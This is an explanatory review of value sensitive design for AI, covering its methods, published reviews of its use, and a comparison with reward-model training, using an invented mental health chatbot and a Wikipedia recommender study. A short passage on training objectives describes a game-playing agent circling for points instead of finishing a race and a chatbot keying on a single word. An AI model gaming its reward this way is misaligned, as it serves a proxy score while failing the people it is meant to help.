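# Value sensitive design for AI: what reviews of its practice show, and how it relates to technical alignment

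## What is value sensitive design, and what is technical alignment?

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for designing technology around what matters to the people it affects. Designers identify those people, find out what they care about, and design the product's features to reflect it. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed VSD in the 1990s, and researchers have since applied it to AI systems such as robots, drones and chatbots. Technical alignment is a separate line of research, rooted in machine learning, on making AI systems pursue the goals and follow the norms their developers intend. People in both fields speak of building human values into machines, but a VSD project starts with interviews and definitions and works towards a list of requirements, while an alignment researcher starts with a training process and asks what behaviour it will produce.

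### Origins, and what counts as a value

In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman and Hendry (2019) trace the method to a 1992 paper in which Friedman and Peter Kahn analysed human agency and responsible computer system design. Friedman first used the name in a 1996 magazine article. In 1999 she and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where the three set up a laboratory for the method. They borrowed from older traditions, including computer ethics and participatory design, which brought workers into the design of their own tools. They widened the scope beyond the workplace to homes, schools and public life, and beyond cooperation and democracy to any value with moral weight.

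In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), Friedman, Kahn and Borning defined a value very broadly, as whatever a person or group considers important in life. Their examples ranged from friendship and clean air to morning tea. Friedman and Hendry later added "with a focus on ethics and morality". Even so, what people find important and what is morally valuable can differ. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) notes that some people find it important to treat those of another race or gender differently, but that does not make discrimination valuable. He concludes that designers cannot take stakeholders' stated values at face value and have to ask, ideally together with the stakeholders, which values there is good reason to pursue.

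Friedman and colleagues listed thirteen values to help designers notice ones they might otherwise miss. Nine draw on two traditions in moral philosophy, one concerned with duties and rights and the other with consequences. These nine are privacy, autonomy, trust, accountability, informed consent, human welfare, freedom from bias, property, and universal usability, which means that everyone can use the technology successfully. The group added calmness, courtesy, identity and environmental sustainability because they bear on system design. Each value has a working definition. Autonomy, for instance, is people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways they believe will help them achieve their goals. Friedman and colleagues said the list was incomplete. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, found that Friedman and her co-authors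 were at first vaguely permissive about whether values are universal, then claimed that some are, and later declined to give a definitive answer.

### The three investigations

A VSD project consists of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. A chatbot for people with depression is a convenient example because Yoo, Rodriguez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, have already asked people with depression what they want from one. Their study supplies the empirical investigation, and a team building a real product would have to add the other two, roughly as follows.

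The conceptual investigation starts by identifying who is affected. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output. Here, they are the person typing and perhaps a therapist who reads a summary. Indirect stakeholders do neither but are still affected, such as a sister whose marriage the user describes to the chatbot. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, which designers often built for hospitals, insurers and doctors with too little regard for patients' privacy. Since almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder, they suggest prioritising people the system affects strongly and large groups it affects somewhat.

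The team also has to define each value, because the definition affects practical decisions such as how to build a database. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy in the legal and moral literature: keeping information secret, controlling who gets it, and "contextual integrity", the idea that information should be shared only where people find that appropriate (with a doctor, say, but not with an employer).

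In the empirical investigation, researchers study stakeholders through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. Yoo and colleagues built a chatbot, Zenny, on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and had 17 people with experience of depression try it in one-hour interview sessions. The researchers judged a real-world release too risky, so they used prepared scenarios, such as setting goals, leaving the house regularly or looking for a different therapist. They identified five values from the chats and follow-up answers: informational support, emotional support, personalisation, privacy and crisis management.

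Only privacy appears by name on the list of thirteen. A designer could file the other four under human welfare, but would lose most of what the participants said. This is the argument for drawing values from stakeholders (bottom-up) rather than taking them from an existing list or theory (top-down). The bottom-up approach can also miss values. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, point out that stakeholders may fail to articulate something important and that researchers may not identify a crucial group. Yoo and colleagues interviewed people with depression, so the sister had no say. They also found that their participants were much more excited about such chatbots than earlier researchers, who had concentrated on the dangers.

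Two of the five values conflict. If a user writes that she is thinking of suicide, a chatbot that alerts a relative may save her life, but it also discloses something she may have told a machine because she could tell nobody else. The VSD term for this is a value tension. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat such a conflict as a constraint on possible designs, not as an either/or choice. The strategies van de Poel lists include setting a minimum threshold for each value, looking for a new design that avoids the conflict, and specifying one of the values differently. For example, if the team understands privacy as control, the user could decide in advance, while she is feeling well, whom the chatbot may contact and when. That would reduce the tension for users who make the choice, but not for those who refuse and later need help.

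*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes a technique called "value dams and flows" for cases where stakeholders disagree. Designers first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams), then favour the remaining options that many people like (the flows).

The technical investigation concerns the technology itself. Designers examine how existing mechanisms support or hinder a value, or build new ones to support it. For the second task they need to turn an abstract value into something an engineer can implement. Van de Poel's tool for this is a hierarchy with three levels: the value, a norm that says what respecting the value means in the given setting, and design requirements that put the norm into practice. He works through the three conceptions of privacy for a health app, and the same exercise for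 the chatbot gives quite different products:

| Conception of privacy | Norm for the chatbot | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nobody else learns what the user wrote | Collect as little as possible, store it anonymously, delete it after a set time |
| Control | The user decides who sees what, and may change her mind | An interface for giving and withdrawing permission; a database that records each decision |
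| Contextual integrity | Information goes only where sharing it is fitting | Rules on sharing, settled beforehand, and data streams that the system can restrict by recipient |

Designers choose a row based on the conceptual work, what stakeholders say and, to a fair extent, their own judgement, since the method doesn't prescribe a choice.

The investigations are supposed to feed back into one another. In an early project on web browsers, Friedman's group defined informed consent by five criteria and used them to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies over five years. In 1999, as in 1995, the default was to accept every cookie. The group then redesigned the Mozilla browser to make cookies visible as sites set them. Empirical evaluations during the redesign changed the group's definition of informed consent. It added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because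 people who face too many requests for consent may stop paying attention to any of them. Projects on AI seldom report this kind of feedback, which is one of several ways in which reviewers find the method unevenly applied.

### Intended, embodied and realised values

When someone says that a system "has" a value, they may mean one of three things. The intended value is what the designers set out to serve. The embodied value is what the product's design serves when people use it properly. The realised value is what comes about in actual use. Suppose the team intends the chatbot to give emotional support. If its replies are cold, the value is intended but not embodied, and the team must redesign the chatbot. If the replies help in ordinary use, but one user drops her therapist for the chatbot and gets worse, the design may embody the value even though it is not realised in her case. Better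 guidance for users might then be enough.

Philosophers dispute how much designers' intentions should matter in deciding which values an artefact embodies. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that if embodied values depend on intentions, those values become hard to identify and cannot change over time. He would look instead at which actions an artefact makes more likely in the circumstances. A more pressing problem for practitioners is that, as van de Poel admits, there are currently no good methods for validating that a design embeds the values its makers intended. The obvious approach is to test a prototype in proper use, but this assumes that the product will keep behaving as it did in the test.

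### Training towards an objective

Most of the requirements in the table can be met with ordinary software. A programmer writes the permission screen, and it appears every time. The chatbot's replies are different, because nobody writes out the answer to a suicidal message line by line. *LLM Use for Mental Health* (2025) notes that developers of traditional software can encode values deterministically, whereas a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, learns them from large datasets and represents them probabilistically.

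Developers instead choose an objective, a numerical measure of success, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model to raise its score. In reinforcement learning, the measure is a reward that the system receives for its actions. For chatbots, a second model trained on human judgements often supplies this reward.

The objective may be wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It went in circles, scoring highly but never finishing the race. The algorithm worked well, but the score was a poor proxy for what the developers wanted. A mental health chatbot whose objective is to maximise session length could fail in the same way, by keeping distressed people talking.

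Even when the objective is sound, the system may also learn something else that scores just as well in training. Suppose developers reward the chatbot for recognising users in danger, and nearly all the dangerous cases in the training data contain the word "suicide". The model may learn to react to the word. It would then score very well in training but miss a user who wrote that her family would be better off without her.

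### Whose values, and how to make a system follow them

Fixing both faults would not settle whether the chatbot should call the relative. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, makes this distinction by dividing the alignment problem into two parts. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values those should be, and who has the right to decide. The word "alignment" doesn't specify what a system should be aligned with, since it could follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these differ. A user who asks for help hiding her symptoms from her doctor has given a clear instruction that is probably against her interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise criticizes the usual definition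 of the field for not specifying what or whose values are the target.

Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis", his name for the idea that engineers could solve the technical part of alignment first and load in whatever values society settled on later. Reinforcement learning maximises a quantity over time, so it suits moral theories that also tell agents to maximise something, such as utilitarianism. Rights are harder to fit in because they forbid doing certain things to a person, however large the total benefit. The choice of technique may therefore limit the choice of values. Developers who have a system infer values from human behaviour must still make the normative decisions of whose behaviour to use and whether to leave out people who behave badly. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, likewise says that separating the technical and normative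 parts helps to narrow a research paper but can hide how they interact.

VSD has dealt with the normative question from its beginnings. The publisher's description of *Human Values and the Design of Computer Technology*, which Friedman edited in 1997, includes the question "Whose values?", and stakeholder analysis is a procedure for answering it. On the technical side, VSD practitioners could largely assume that if they wrote a good requirement, an engineer could build a system that met it and the system would keep meeting it.

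### Why machine learning strains the method

Umbrello and van de Poel argue that this assumption fails for systems that learn. They imagine a tax office that wants a neural network to select tax returns for closer scrutiny without bias. A conventional VSD team would translate freedom from bias into a requirement to leave out ethnicity, as well as postcode, which can stand in for it. But the training cases may be unrepresentative, or the civil servants whose decisions the network imitates may be prejudiced. Even after the team has dealt with both problems, the network may behave as though it followed a biased rule that nobody encoded. Such a bias is emergent, because it arises from the learning, and opaque, because people who inspect the network may not be able to see it. Learning can also "disembody" a value, which happens when the system adapts in a way that removes a value its designers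 had successfully built in.

The tax office is invented, so the example shows that this can happen, but not how often. The worry about disembodied values applies most directly to systems that keep learning in use. If a model stays fixed between releases, the danger arises each time it is retrained. Umbrello and van de Poel do not think the problem is insurmountable. One remedy they mention is to have the algorithm optimise for fairness as well as for catching fraud, which means changing the objective, as alignment researchers do.

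They propose three changes to VSD itself:

- **Norms specific to AI.** Between values and design requirements, designers insert seven principles from work on "AI for social good". These include testing a system in small steps before wider release, protecting privacy, and explaining a system in terms its audience can follow.
- **Promoted and respected values.** A design should promote some social good, for which they turn to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and must respect human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Promoted values become criteria to satisfy as far as possible; respected values become limits that a design may not cross.
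- **The whole life cycle.** Designers keep monitoring the system after release and redesign it when its effects on values drift.

Their example is Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's public health institute launched in April 2020. They treat it as a contact-tracing app, although they describe users donating health data, such as resting heart rate and sleep, which the institute used to map possible infections by postcode. The app is meant to promote the value of public health. They derive norms of privacy and fairness from the duty to prevent harm, and then derive technical requirements from those norms. The context raises further concerns, because employers might make a voluntary app compulsory and people with a false sense of security might keep less distance from others. Since nobody can reliably predict such behaviour without testing, they recommend trials that expand in stages,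 as with new medicines.

They applied the scheme after the institute had released the app, so the case shows that the scheme can organise known worries, but not that it would have produced a better app. Most of those worries are about data and human behaviour, so the app hardly tests the scheme against the problem that prompted it, a system that departs from the values its designers gave it as it learns.

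## What do reviews find when value sensitive design is applied to AI?

Some reviewers count which parts of the VSD method researchers used in published projects. Others examine the step-by-step processes available to teams building AI. Both groups find that people do more to identify values than to build them into a product and check the result. The reviewers disagree on several other points, largely because each team included different work.

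### VSD across all technologies

Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, searched for publications from 1996 to 2016. They found 229, obtained 219, and excluded 106 that carried out none of VSD's three investigations. Of the remaining 113, 63 only analysed values, 22 contributed individual techniques and 11 proposed extensions to VSD. The other 17 were projects in which researchers used the full method to develop a technology.

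Researchers reported iterating, or going back and forth between investigations, in only four of the 17 projects. One of the four was the Mozilla cookie project, so that well-known case is not typical. Sixteen projects began with the conceptual investigation. Seven of those went straight to technical work and consulted stakeholders only afterwards. Winkler and Spiekermann advise against this order when a team has no time to iterate, because stakeholders can deepen the team's understanding of a value before it designs anything.

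The projects were also hard to reproduce. Three described a specific method for identifying stakeholders. Seven recognised that values might conflict, but only one used a structured method, value dams and flows, to deal with the conflict. In 11 projects, the researchers relied mostly on their own knowledge to match values to known features, such as encryption for security. Four projects reported iterating, but the true number could be higher because some teams may have done more than they wrote down.

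Gerdes and Frandsen (2023) reviewed almost three decades of VSD to see what had happened to the technical investigations and found, according to Cociancig and Heuer, that researchers often neglect them. All 17 projects in Winkler and Spiekermann's review include technical work, but only because they excluded projects without it. The neglect shows up in the papers they left out, 63 of which stopped at analysing values.

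### Seven processes for designing AI

In 2023 three researchers with backgrounds mainly in design published a critical review of processes for making AI ethical, responsible or human-centred. Only six of the 593 papers they found in three academic databases introduced a process with concrete steps a team could follow. They found a seventh process through a web search for industry tools.

They judged each process on whether it covers every major phase, from first ideas to monitoring after release, comes with detailed instructions or a toolkit, and includes all three VSD investigations. They also looked at whether the values come from a list, from stakeholders or from both, and whether the team builds a prototype and shows it to outsiders, so that someone can assess value embodiment before the product is finished.

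IEEE 7000, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, is strongest on the early stages of a project. A team describes the system and its setting, asks stakeholders for their values, ranks them, and records the core values and any conflicts in a "Value Registry". It then turns the values into requirements and checks these with stakeholders. The team may organise the last stage, the design itself, as it likes, provided it follows the registry and keeps stakeholders involved. In Z-Inspection, AI designers and experts in the field of use work through scenarios, identify ethical problems, compare them with the European Union's list of values for trustworthy AI, and agree on a strategy for resolving them.

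Two processes focus on the machine learning. In value-sensitive algorithm design (VSAD), developers learn what stakeholders want, prototype several suitable algorithms, deploy them in the community and refine them using feedback. They judge the result by its acceptability and effects on the community as well as its accuracy. In requirements specification for machine-learned components (RSMLC), a team agrees on what matters in a domain, visualises the dataset to see how well it represents that domain, trains several models to compare their trade-offs, and records any remaining gaps in coverage.

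The reviewers call Umbrello and van de Poel's adaptation of VSD "VSD2AI". The other two processes come from companies. Teams using Microsoft's HAX Workbook pick one of Microsoft's principles for responsible AI, brainstorm how it could benefit or harm users, and then set and prioritise requirements. The consultancy PwC's process runs from corporate strategy to monitoring and deals mostly with risk and accountability.

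| Process | Covers all phases | Practical guidance | Three investigations | Source of values | Prototype shown to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | No, mainly early | Yes | Yes | Both | No |
| Z-Inspection | No, mainly early | No | Yes | Both | No |
| VSAD | Yes | Technical part only | Yes | Stakeholders | Yes |
| RSMLC | No, mainly early | Technical part only | Yes | Stakeholders | No |
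| VSD2AI | In part | Some | Yes | Both | Yes |
| Microsoft HAX | No, mainly early | Yes | Technical only, in part | List | No |
| PwC | Yes | No | No conceptual; others unclear | List | No |

None of the seven meets every criterion. VSAD comes closest, falling short only on guidance. A team using it for the mental health chatbot would know how to compare candidate models but would get little help deciding whom to interview or how. With IEEE 7000, the same team would have a well-documented registry of values but no instructions for testing whether the chatbot's replies served those values. Both company processes rely on fixed lists, and the reviewers suggest the companies may do this to save time and money.

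To address these gaps, the reviewers recommend that processes cover the middle phases of design and implementation, where values identified at the start can get lost. Processes should also include instructions or toolkits, and state which VSD investigation each activity belongs to, so that practitioners understand its purpose. Teams may start from a list of values but should also ask stakeholders. They should build prototypes and have people assess the values in them while the design can still change.

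The scores in the table are the reviewers' own judgements, and some criteria were easy to meet. Any step for identifying stakeholders counted as a conceptual investigation, so a process could meet that criterion without requiring anyone to define privacy. At least one score is open to dispute, because the reviewers wrote that VSD2AI does not mention deployment and monitoring, although Umbrello and van de Poel tell designers to keep monitoring a system after release. The reviewers also acknowledge that they write as designers, and engineers might have chosen different criteria.

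A high score would not show that a process works, either. The reviewers found that support for the processes came mainly from conceptual case studies and expected benefits. VSAD is a partial exception, since its creators tried it in a field study. The reviewers also found that the creators did not specify which types of AI their processes suit.

### What AI researchers made of two toolkits

Two of the three reviewers then looked more closely at practical guidance. In spring 2023, they and two colleagues from Nokia Bell Labs held four online workshops, described in *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 17 early-career AI researchers, 16 of them students. They worked with two sets of prompt cards for developers. The 20 cards from Nokia each had a suggested action, such as documenting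 the system's components, and the seven from MIT came with examples and case studies.

The participants first matched the Nokia cards to the thirteen VSD values, as three of the researchers had already done. The two groups agreed on 17 of the 20 cards. The researchers had matched the other three to accountability, while the participants chose informed consent, universal usability and human welfare. Sadek and colleagues conclude that VSD's values closely match those of "responsible AI", the usual industry term for values such as fairness and transparency.

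This test was easy to pass because participants had to choose from VSD's own list. Even so, the agreed matches used only six of the thirteen values. Almost all participants struggled with "calmness" and "courtesy", which they found unfamiliar as terms for AI ethics. The list has no entry for transparency, and participants tended to place cards about it under trust. The researchers recommend updating the list, because more transparency does not always mean more trust. For example, a model that discloses its low confidence in a prediction may seem more honest but less competent.

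In the second exercise, participants listed what a team should do to make a health chatbot responsible. Whichever set they used first, they produced more ideas with the Nokia cards (84 and 69) than with the MIT cards (42 and 35). This is unsurprising, since the Nokia set had almost three times as many cards. Two of the study's four authors worked for Nokia.

Participants complained that the Nokia cards raised issues without explaining how to deal with them, and that the tool reported progress whatever a user typed in. Some found the MIT recommendations so broad that each resembled a PhD project. When asked whether they had considered something, one participant answered, "no, and I didn't have time to".

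Sadek and colleagues drew six guidelines from the workshops. Toolkit makers should use open-ended prompts to get teams talking, and add examples and mention stakeholders to encourage empathy. They should let users return to earlier steps, respond to what users write, and give them results they can save and share. The sixth guideline is to build values into the recommendations so that developers don't have to think about each one. This would suit busy developers, but it lets the toolkit's makers choose the values. The 2023 review had made much the same criticism of the company processes.

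### Published studies of VSD and AI

Cociancig and Heuer reviewed how researchers report applying value sensitive design (VSD) to AI. They searched the Scopus database for abstracts containing "value sensitive design" and found 474 records from 2000 to 2024. After screening, they kept 37 studies that applied at least one VSD investigation to an AI system. Thirty-four of these included a conceptual investigation, and 21 included all three types (conceptual, empirical and technical).

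Only one of the 37 studies reported repeating any phase of the design, yet the reviewers describe several in which researchers refined prototypes after feedback from users or designers. Presumably the reviewers did not count a revised prototype as a repeated design phase. Other researchers collected feedback but left the redesign for future work.

Most researchers took their initial values from the literature, and some then checked them with stakeholders in interviews, workshops or focus groups. Autonomy appeared in 17 studies and privacy in 15, while universal usability appeared in none. Few researchers explained how they had identified stakeholders. In the technical investigation, researchers usually translated values into design requirements, typically without a set procedure. In one of the reviewed studies, Bozdag and van de Poel concede that "usually more than one translation is possible",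 as the three versions of privacy for the chatbot illustrate.

The studies covered AI systems ranging from drones and missiles to voice assistants. Only one mentioned generative AI, and that study was about recommender systems. The review's evidence therefore comes almost entirely from systems with narrower purposes than today's large language models.

Cociancig and Heuer recommend that researchers disclose their own values, since researchers often decide which values a study examines. They also recommend that researchers check their translations, for example by showing mock-ups to designers or comparing the design with an existing system. To illustrate, they sketch a psychotherapy chatbot project. The team would identify stakeholders in an internal workshop, interview users about their values, and ask another group, such as psychotherapists, about features like data storage and emotional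 responsiveness. It would then build a prototype, compare it with an existing chatbot and repeat the cycle. Cociancig and Heuer did not carry out the project, so the sketch does not test their advice.

Long, Novak and Walsh (2024), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, looked for elements of VSD in health research, whether or not the researchers mentioned the method. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for 2022 and 2023 and found 819 articles, nine of which qualified. Six of the nine identified values. Only two analysed the context of use, and only those two included prototyping.

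One of the nine studies, by Cenci and colleagues, concerned a location-tracking app for people with dementia in a Danish municipality. Its 41 participants included people with dementia, relatives, volunteers and care staff, who discussed conflicts between values such as safety and privacy in a series of workshops. Most of the other studies asked narrower questions, often about whether clinicians or patients would trust a tool. Long and colleagues found little attention to values that concern a whole organisation or society, such as employees' well-being or justice. They write that they cannot yet recommend broad uptake of VSD in health AI because the studies are so few and varied. They searched a single database over two years, so they may have missed relevant work, particularly in computer science.

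### Why the reviews disagree

The reviews first disagree about whether VSD neglects technical work. Gerdes and Frandsen found that it does in general, but Cociancig and Heuer could not confirm this for AI. They write that almost all the studies they reviewed integrate the three investigations, which overstates their own figure of 21 out of 37 (57%). In Winkler and Spiekermann's sample, the comparable figure is 17 out of 113 (15%).

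Much of the gap probably comes from the reviews' inclusion criteria. Cociancig and Heuer excluded 155 papers because they applied no VSD investigation, and others because they did not apply VSD to a technology or dealt with something other than AI. General discussions of values, the papers least likely to contain technical work, were unlikely to meet these criteria. Winkler and Spiekermann also excluded papers without an investigation, but the 113 they kept include the 63 that only analysed values, as well as papers about the method itself.

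How many technical investigations reviewers find also depends on how they define technical work. Cociancig and Heuer counted translating values into requirements, which a researcher can do on paper. By that standard, a team that wrote out the privacy requirements for the chatbot would have carried out a technical investigation without working on a model. Reviewers who looked for working prototypes would find fewer cases, as Long and colleagues did when they found two out of nine.

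Cociancig and Heuer also report that researchers do not adapt their methods to the type of AI, so that a study of military drones proceeds much like a study of language software. This finding covers only researchers who use unmodified VSD. Cociancig and Heuer wanted to examine VSD in its original form, so they excluded any study that extended it or integrated it into a new method. Their examples of such adaptations are Z-Inspection, VSAD and VSD2AI's source, which means that three of the seven processes in the 2023 review are the kind of work they excluded. We therefore can't tell from their finding how many other researchers have changed VSD to suit AI.

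The disagreement over top-down values is partly a misunderstanding. The 2023 review repeats an older criticism that VSD relies too heavily on its list of supposedly universal values. Cociancig and Heuer say their results contradict this, since they found no general preference for values taken from a list (top-down) or from stakeholders (bottom-up). But the 2023 reviewers had themselves found that two AI processes used lists, two asked stakeholders and three did both. They also assessed the instructions in each process, whereas Cociancig and Heuer assessed what researchers reported.

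Cociancig and Heuer are not entirely consistent about where values came from. In their results section, they report that most values came from the top down more often than from the bottom up. In their discussion, they stress that most values came from both directions, with human welfare mainly top-down and sustainability mainly bottom-up. Their chart of sources covers only the thirteen values on the VSD list, so it probably understates the stakeholders' contribution. For example, in a study of stress-management software that Long and colleagues also include, Kerr and colleagues took values such as privacy and autonomy from the literature, then surveyed 170 employees of a Swiss insurer. The employees' answers added integrability, user-friendliness and digital independence, none of which is on the VSD list.

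### Missing evidence of outcomes

If a project used all three investigations, iterated between them and drew its values from stakeholders, it would do well in any of these reviews. Nobody would yet know, though, whether its product served people better than one designed in the ordinary way. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) lists evaluation as one of the field's large unsolved problems. According to the paper, many people claimed in the early years that designers could not deal with values explicitly in technical work, and a finished project such as the cookie redesign was evidence that they could. The questions now are how to do it well and what effects it has.

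They suggest four ways to evaluate the method as a whole. Researchers could show that it produces designs supporting moral values in many fields, that stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of standard design, or that it succeeds on projects where standard design has failed. They could also convince specific audiences that VSD works, though this alone would measure persuasion more than success. Stakeholder acceptance is the most direct test, but it requires a comparison with another design process, and none of the reviews reports one.

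Failures would also be informative, though hard to interpret. If a chatbot designed with VSD left its users worse off, the cause might be the method, an unskilled designer, or a team that applied the method badly. Friedman and colleagues therefore want a shared collection of successful and failed projects for researchers to study, although design researchers usually publish only the successes.

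## How does asking stakeholders for their values compare with specifying an objective for machine learning?

A team that wants its mental health chatbot to reflect what people care about could interview them, as a VSD project would. It could also show them pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train the chatbot on the answers. The two methods collect different information and treat disagreement differently.

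### Reasons and choices

Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, compare VSD with two approaches common in AI research: writing values into a system as rules or constraints, usually taken from an ethical theory, and having the system learn values from human choices. They argue that developers who use either approach still need to find out what matters to the particular people their system affects, and they propose doing this with unfinished stories. In one story, two parents ordering a robot nanny online have to choose attributes such as its personality, skin colour and gender, and the participant writes what happens next. Liao and Muller tried the idea with six volunteers and in a short workshop. They found interviews effective at bringing out the reasoning behind a choice, including which values people put first and where those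 values conflicted.

A person's choice can be a misleading guide to their values when seen without its context. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, imagine someone who normally cycles to work for the sake of the environment. In severe weather she drives, and makes up for it by not using the car at the weekend. A system that recorded only her choice to drive that day would infer that she prefers driving.

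*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* suggests that the values behind people's choices may differ from the ones they cite when asked to justify them. The review describes an experiment by Siebert and colleagues on estimating how people rank their values. Most of the accuracy came from the motivations people stated, and adding their actual choices improved the estimates only a little.

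| | Value elicitation in VSD | Learning a reward from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Direct and indirect stakeholders chosen by the designers | Often paid crowdworkers, sometimes users |
| What they supply | Reasons, stories and objections | A choice between two outputs |
| How conflict is handled | Designers drop options, set limits or look for a new design | The model fits one set of scores to everybody's choices |
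| What comes out | Written requirements | A score for any output, which training tries to raise |
| How the result is checked | Stakeholders try a prototype | Developers test the scores on unused comparisons, then test the trained system |

Comparisons have a large practical advantage because a chatbot can produce an endless variety of replies, and nobody can tell from a list of requirements which of two sympathetic sentences is better. A model trained on comparisons can score both, even if both are new.

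### How comparisons steer training

The model that does the scoring is called a reward model. Let r_A and r_B be its scores for replies A and B. Developers commonly assume that the scores predict people's choices as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the model predicts that people will choose A half the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the prediction is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the prediction is 95%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the difference. For each comparison, the training algorithm calculates the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model to raise that probability.

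The reward model then replaces the raters. The chatbot writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, because a reward model can give high scores to strange text unlike anything the raters judged.

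In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) object that merging many people's judgements into a single reward loses information about where those people disagree. They add that preferences are not the same as values.

### An invented example: 100 users and two designs

Suppose 100 users compare two designs for how the chatbot should respond when someone writes about suicide. Design A alerts a relative at once. Design B gives the person the number of a crisis line and offers to contact a relative if the person agrees. Sixty users prefer A and 40 prefer B.

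The reward model fits these choices best when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.6, which gives a gap between the two rewards of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405. A system that purely maximises the reward will pick A every time, as it would if the vote were 51 to 49 (a gap of 0.04) or 90 to 10 (a gap of 2.20).

The penalty for departing from the original behaviour can reduce this effect. If the original chatbot chose A and B equally often, training with a penalty of strength β would ideally make it choose A with probability σ(0.405/β). That is 60% at β = 1, the same as A's share of the vote, but about 98% at β = 0.1. How much the minority's preference affects the chatbot's behaviour therefore depends on β, a technical setting.

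Now suppose that 15 of the 40 object strongly to A, perhaps because they are afraid of the relative. Under value dams and flows, designers first discard any option that too many people strongly oppose. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have used a threshold of roughly 7–10%. With a threshold of 10%, the 15 objectors block A. If few people strongly object to B, the team builds B, although most users preferred A. In the comparison data, the 15 look the same as the 25 who mildly prefer B, so the fitted gap is 0.405 whether or not anyone objects strongly.

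The designers choose the threshold, and Friedman and colleagues call the right level an open research question. At 20%, A would remain an option and its greater popularity would count in its favour. If 12 people also objected strongly to B, a 10% threshold would eliminate both designs and the team would have to invent a third. People who know the rule also have a reason to exaggerate their objections, and a small group can block a design for bad reasons as easily as for good ones.

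Both procedures leave out people who weren't asked. If all 100 participants are users, the relatives who would receive the alerts have no say in either result. Designers using VSD are supposed to look for such indirect stakeholders, but that helps only if they do it. Developers could also recruit relatives to compare replies, though nothing in the formula would lead them to.

Some alignment methods partly address the complaint about averaging by keeping groups or objectives separate. Tzeng and Dignum cite work by Lera-Leri and colleagues on combining the value systems of people with different ethical principles, and by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues on training agents to satisfy several moral values. In the example, developers could fit one reward model to the 15 strong objectors and another to the remaining 85 people. The 85 split 60 to 25 in favour of A, so their model would give A a reward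 ln(2.4) ≈ 0.88 higher than B. The 15 all chose B, so the reward gap in favour of B in their model would grow without limit unless the developers capped it. If the cap were above 0.88, a rule that minimises the largest loss to any group would select B, as dams and flows did.

However, the developers would have to ask who objected strongly to form those groups, because the comparisons don't contain that information. If they divided people by age or diagnosis instead, the objectors might be scattered across the groups and outvoted in each. Tzeng and Dignum therefore treat combining values as a problem of ethics and social choice as well as optimisation.

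### A field study on Wikipedia

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018) used stakeholders' values to shape an algorithm and then deployed it. Their paper, *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, is the field study behind VSAD, one of the seven processes in the 2023 review. They built a tool to recommend new members to WikiProjects, groups of volunteers who improve Wikipedia's coverage of a topic such as medicine or military history. There were about 2,157 WikiProjects at the peak, but only 506 were active in July 2017.

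Zhu and colleagues write that machine learning developers usually pick something to predict and train a model on historical data. The researchers instead began by posting questions on the discussion pages of 23 active Wikipedia projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. Organisers tended to want to recruit experienced editors who already worked on their topic. Wikipedia as a whole also needed to keep beginners, and earlier research suggested that personal ties to a project's members predict success as well as shared interests do. Organisers also wanted to stay in charge of recruitment, and one said the point was "not to coldly spam invites by algorithm".

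The researchers followed a version of dams and flows. They ruled out fully automatic invitations, so the tool suggested candidates and the organisers decided whom to invite. Where stakeholders wanted different things, the researchers built several options, including two ranking formulas based on editors' interests and two based on their connections with current members. The tool ranked beginners (5 to 99 edits) separately from experienced newcomers (100 to 999 edits) so that the experienced newcomers would not crowd out the beginners.

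The researchers sent out four batches of recommendations over six months. After the first, organisers pointed out that some of the suggested editors were vandals, so the researchers filtered out people whom Wikipedia had blocked, banned or warned. They also rewrote explanations that organisers had found unhelpful.

Sixteen organisers actively used the tool. They received 385 recommendations and sent 100 invitations, inviting beginners and experienced newcomers at nearly equal rates (32% and 34%). The most successful formula simply counted a candidate's recent edits to the project's articles. Organisers invited 47% of the people it suggested, compared with 16–28% for the other three formulas.

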